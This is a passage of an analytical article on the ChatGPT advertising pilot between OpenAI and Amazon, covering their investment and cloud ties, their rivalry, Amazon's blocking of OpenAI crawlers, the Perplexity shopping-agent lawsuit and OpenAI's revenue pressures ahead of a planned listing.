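OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. In August, Friar told staff that it might do so sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Growth has not held up, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering the amount and its valuation. Its rival Anthropic went public in November, and by early December its shares were trading 45% above their initial price.

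At the Axios summit, Friar said investors' main worries include users' trust and OpenAI's ability to earn money from people who don't pay. Ads could help OpenAI earn that money, but they could also reduce users' trust. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) covers a report that OpenAI now wants employees to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of gaining users. Critics of the ads have long worried about how pressure to raise revenue would affect ChatGPT's design.

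Ads won't cover OpenAI's losses any time soon. It lost $13.5 billion from operations last quarter, Landymore reports, or about $147 million a day. Ad revenue from Cyber Monday, the best day reported, would have covered an hour and twenty minutes of that loss. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Fortune's source, so it isn't about to run out of money. But its losses give it good reason to present its newest source of income as favourably as it can, and a run rate based on the busiest shopping day of the year makes that income look larger.

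### Amazon as investor, supplier, customer and rival

Amazon and OpenAI had much larger dealings before the ad pilot. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. It committed $15 billion at the start and made the other $35 billion subject to conditions, which reportedly included a stock-market listing. If so, Amazon's investment depends partly on the listing that the ad figures are meant to support.

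OpenAI is also a large customer of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. In November 2025, OpenAI signed a contract worth $38 billion over seven years, and the February agreement added $100 billion over eight years. If OpenAI spread the $138 billion evenly over eight years, it would pay Amazon about $17 billion a year, roughly 20 times OpenAI's estimated ad revenue for 2026. With cloud spending that much larger than ad revenue, neither company would risk the relationship over an ad pilot.

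Money also goes from Amazon to OpenAI, first through the ads Amazon bought for Prime Day and now through the ads it sells to other companies in the pilot.

The companies still compete. Amazon's assistant, Alexa for Shopping, answers many of the same questions as ChatGPT, such as which frying pan works on an induction hob. Amazon can then sell the product in its own store, while ChatGPT usually sends the shopper to another company's website. Amazon also develops AI models, including Ergo, which it released in early December.

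These roles give Amazon conflicting interests in where an advertiser spends its money. Suppose Amazon owned 5% of OpenAI and charged a 10% fee on ChatGPT ads (both figures are invented). If an advertiser moves $100 of spending from Google to ChatGPT and buys the ads through Amazon, Amazon collects a $10 fee. As a shareholder, it also has a claim on 5% of OpenAI's profit from the $100, a claim worth at most $5.

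If the advertiser moves the same $100 from its budget for ads in Amazon's store, Amazon loses $100 of revenue and gets back no more than $15. It therefore has a financial reason to offer ChatGPT ads first to companies that don't advertise in its store. Delta Vacations is one such company, though that may be a coincidence, since holidays suit a chatbot anyway. Whether the next testers are hotels and insurers or brands that sell on Amazon could help show if it is.

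### Why Amazon pays for clicks and blocks crawlers

Amazon bars several of OpenAI's crawlers from its store but paid OpenAI to send shoppers there, because shoppers are worth much more to Amazon than crawlers.

Someone who clicks on a Prime Day ad arrives in Amazon's store and searches there. They see products that other brands have paid to promote, and they may add a phone case to their iPad order. Amazon also learns what they looked at and bought. It chooses which products to advertise, and it can stop paying whenever the clicks cost too much.

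A crawler copies information such as prices and reviews, which took Amazon years to collect, but it doesn't buy anything or look at ads. ChatGPT can use that information to compare Amazon with other shops. A shopper might read Amazon's reviews of a pan in ChatGPT and then buy the pan from Walmart. Amazon would have helped a competitor make the sale, and its advertisers would have lost a chance to reach the shopper.

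Shopping agents, which browse a store and place orders for the user, are a bigger threat to Amazon's $70 billion ad business. If a user asks an agent to find the cheapest induction pan, whether a listing is sponsored is irrelevant to the task. If many people shopped that way, brands would pay Amazon less for sponsored listings.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an agent that can shop on Amazon for users. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser and entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer, and that Amazon mainly wanted people to keep seeing its ads. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued, but an appeals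 court soon put that order on hold.

An agent that hides what it is makes fraud harder to detect, and a shop can reasonably want to know who is logging in. But Amazon would also lose money if agents that identify themselves became popular, so its concern for security also serves its commercial interest. The case is about agents acting inside customers' accounts, which goes further than crawlers reading public product pages, so the outcome won't settle whether Amazon has to admit OpenAI's crawlers.

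Because Amazon blocks the crawlers, ChatGPT's answers tend to send bargain hunters to Amazon's competitors. By advertising below those answers, Amazon is in effect paying for some of the attention it could have had for free. It presumably prefers this to handing over its product data, at least while chatbots bring shops only a small share of their visitors.

The blocks may also help Amazon negotiate, because it would have less to offer OpenAI later if it let the crawlers in now. ChatGPT would be a better shopping service if it could recommend products from the largest online store in the United States. Amazon could offer that access in return for a commission, a licence fee or a say in how its products appear.

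The pilot doesn't seem to have changed any of this. Amazon can sell ChatGPT ads to an airline or a hotel chain without giving OpenAI access to its own store, because the ads link to the advertiser's website. Only ads for products on Amazon would conflict with the blocks, because OpenAI's crawlers have to open an ad's landing page. Amazon could presumably unblock just the advertised pages, so even an expanded pilot wouldn't require it to open much of its store.

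### What OpenAI gains and risks

OpenAI has many small advertisers but has more trouble persuading large ones to spend heavily. Rajeev Nair, co-founder of the measurement company Lifesight, told AdExchanger that spending on ChatGPT would stay in "test" budgets until companies could measure its longer-term effect on sales. Monica Shukla of the agency Mile Marker said many clients saw value in being early, which is a reason to try the ads but not to keep buying them.

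Amazon can help with some of the practical obstacles to buying ads in ChatGPT. Scott Ensign of the agency Butler/Till complained that OpenAI gave almost no instructions for writing context hints and that agencies couldn't manage several advertisers in one place. Amazon's staff can take over much of this work, so OpenAI doesn't need to hire as many salespeople.

The main risk is that OpenAI comes to depend on a competitor. If Amazon's customers spent $200 million a year on ChatGPT ads, that would be 10% of OpenAI's ad revenue at the November rate, and losing it would hurt OpenAI just as it was trying to impress investors. The same amount is about 0.3% of Amazon's ad revenue, so Amazon could end the arrangement with little loss, which would give it the stronger position in any dispute over fees or access.

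Amazon wouldn't have to end the deal to divert spending from OpenAI. If its staff steered customers towards Prime Video, OpenAI would see only that those customers had spent less. Amazon would also learn which subjects attract clicks in a chatbot and what companies will pay for them, and it could use those lessons when it sells ads in Alexa for Shopping. OpenAI's contract may restrict what Amazon does with data, but Amazon's employees would still remember what worked.

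OpenAI has limited this risk by giving advertisers other ways to buy ads. By August it worked with more than 50 technology and measurement partners, and most advertisers could use Ads Manager without any partner. If Amazon pulled out, its customers could buy directly from OpenAI, although some would have to learn the system first and might decide it wasn't worth the effort.

OpenAI also keeps the most valuable part of the process, the matching system, for itself. Amazon can't copy it by watching campaign totals.

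### What Amazon gains and risks

Amazon has more to gain from keeping its advertisers than from the fees. A 10% fee on $200 million of ads would bring in $20 million a year, about as much as its ad business earns in two and a half hours. But a company that has to leave Amazon DSP to buy ads in ChatGPT might compare prices and move other campaigns too. Amazon probably signed up Netflix and Spotify a year earlier for the same reason, since each new seller gives advertisers one less reason to use a competing system.

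The pilot also lets Amazon see how well chatbot ads work while OpenAI bears most of the cost of developing them. If the ads sell holidays profitably, Amazon can use the idea in its own assistant; otherwise it loses little more than some employees' time. As an investor in OpenAI, Amazon may also welcome early evidence about a business that OpenAI hopes will bring in $100 billion a year.

If ads in ChatGPT work well, they could hurt Amazon's store. People who get used to asking ChatGPT what to buy may stop starting their searches on Amazon, and brands would then move ad money to ChatGPT. Amazon could speed up this shift by helping advertisers learn to use ChatGPT. But staying out wouldn't prevent it, because advertisers can already use Ads Manager or any of Amazon's competitors. Amazon loses less if they buy through Amazon, because it collects a fee and sees what they spend.

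### How much the pilot matters so far

Neither Amazon nor OpenAI has announced plans for a broader alliance, and Amazon's restrictions on OpenAI's crawlers are evidence against one. An alliance is still plausible given Amazon's investment and the cloud contracts, and ads could eventually lead to a wider agreement on shopping.

The pilot looks like a small test, with only one named tester after three months. If 20 testers had each spent $50,000 by early December, which is a generous guess, the total would be $1 million. OpenAI's ad business earned that much every four and a half hours before the holidays, and Amazon's earns it in under eight minutes.

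The pilot can't explain much of OpenAI's growth. The run rate reached $1 billion before Amazon sold its first ad, and it later rose to $3 billion while OpenAI was adding dozens of countries and tens of thousands of advertisers. The $3 billion figure is therefore not proof that the Amazon partnership is working.

The test is small, but it could lead to something bigger. Nair says Lifesight needs about six months of data to estimate how ads in one place affect sales elsewhere, so a tester that started in September might have a useful estimate around March 2027. If Amazon then lets its customers set up ChatGPT campaigns themselves, it was probably happy with the results. A change to Amazon's crawler rules would suggest a much closer relationship, and outsiders could spot it quickly because Amazon lists the crawlers it blocks in a public file on its website.
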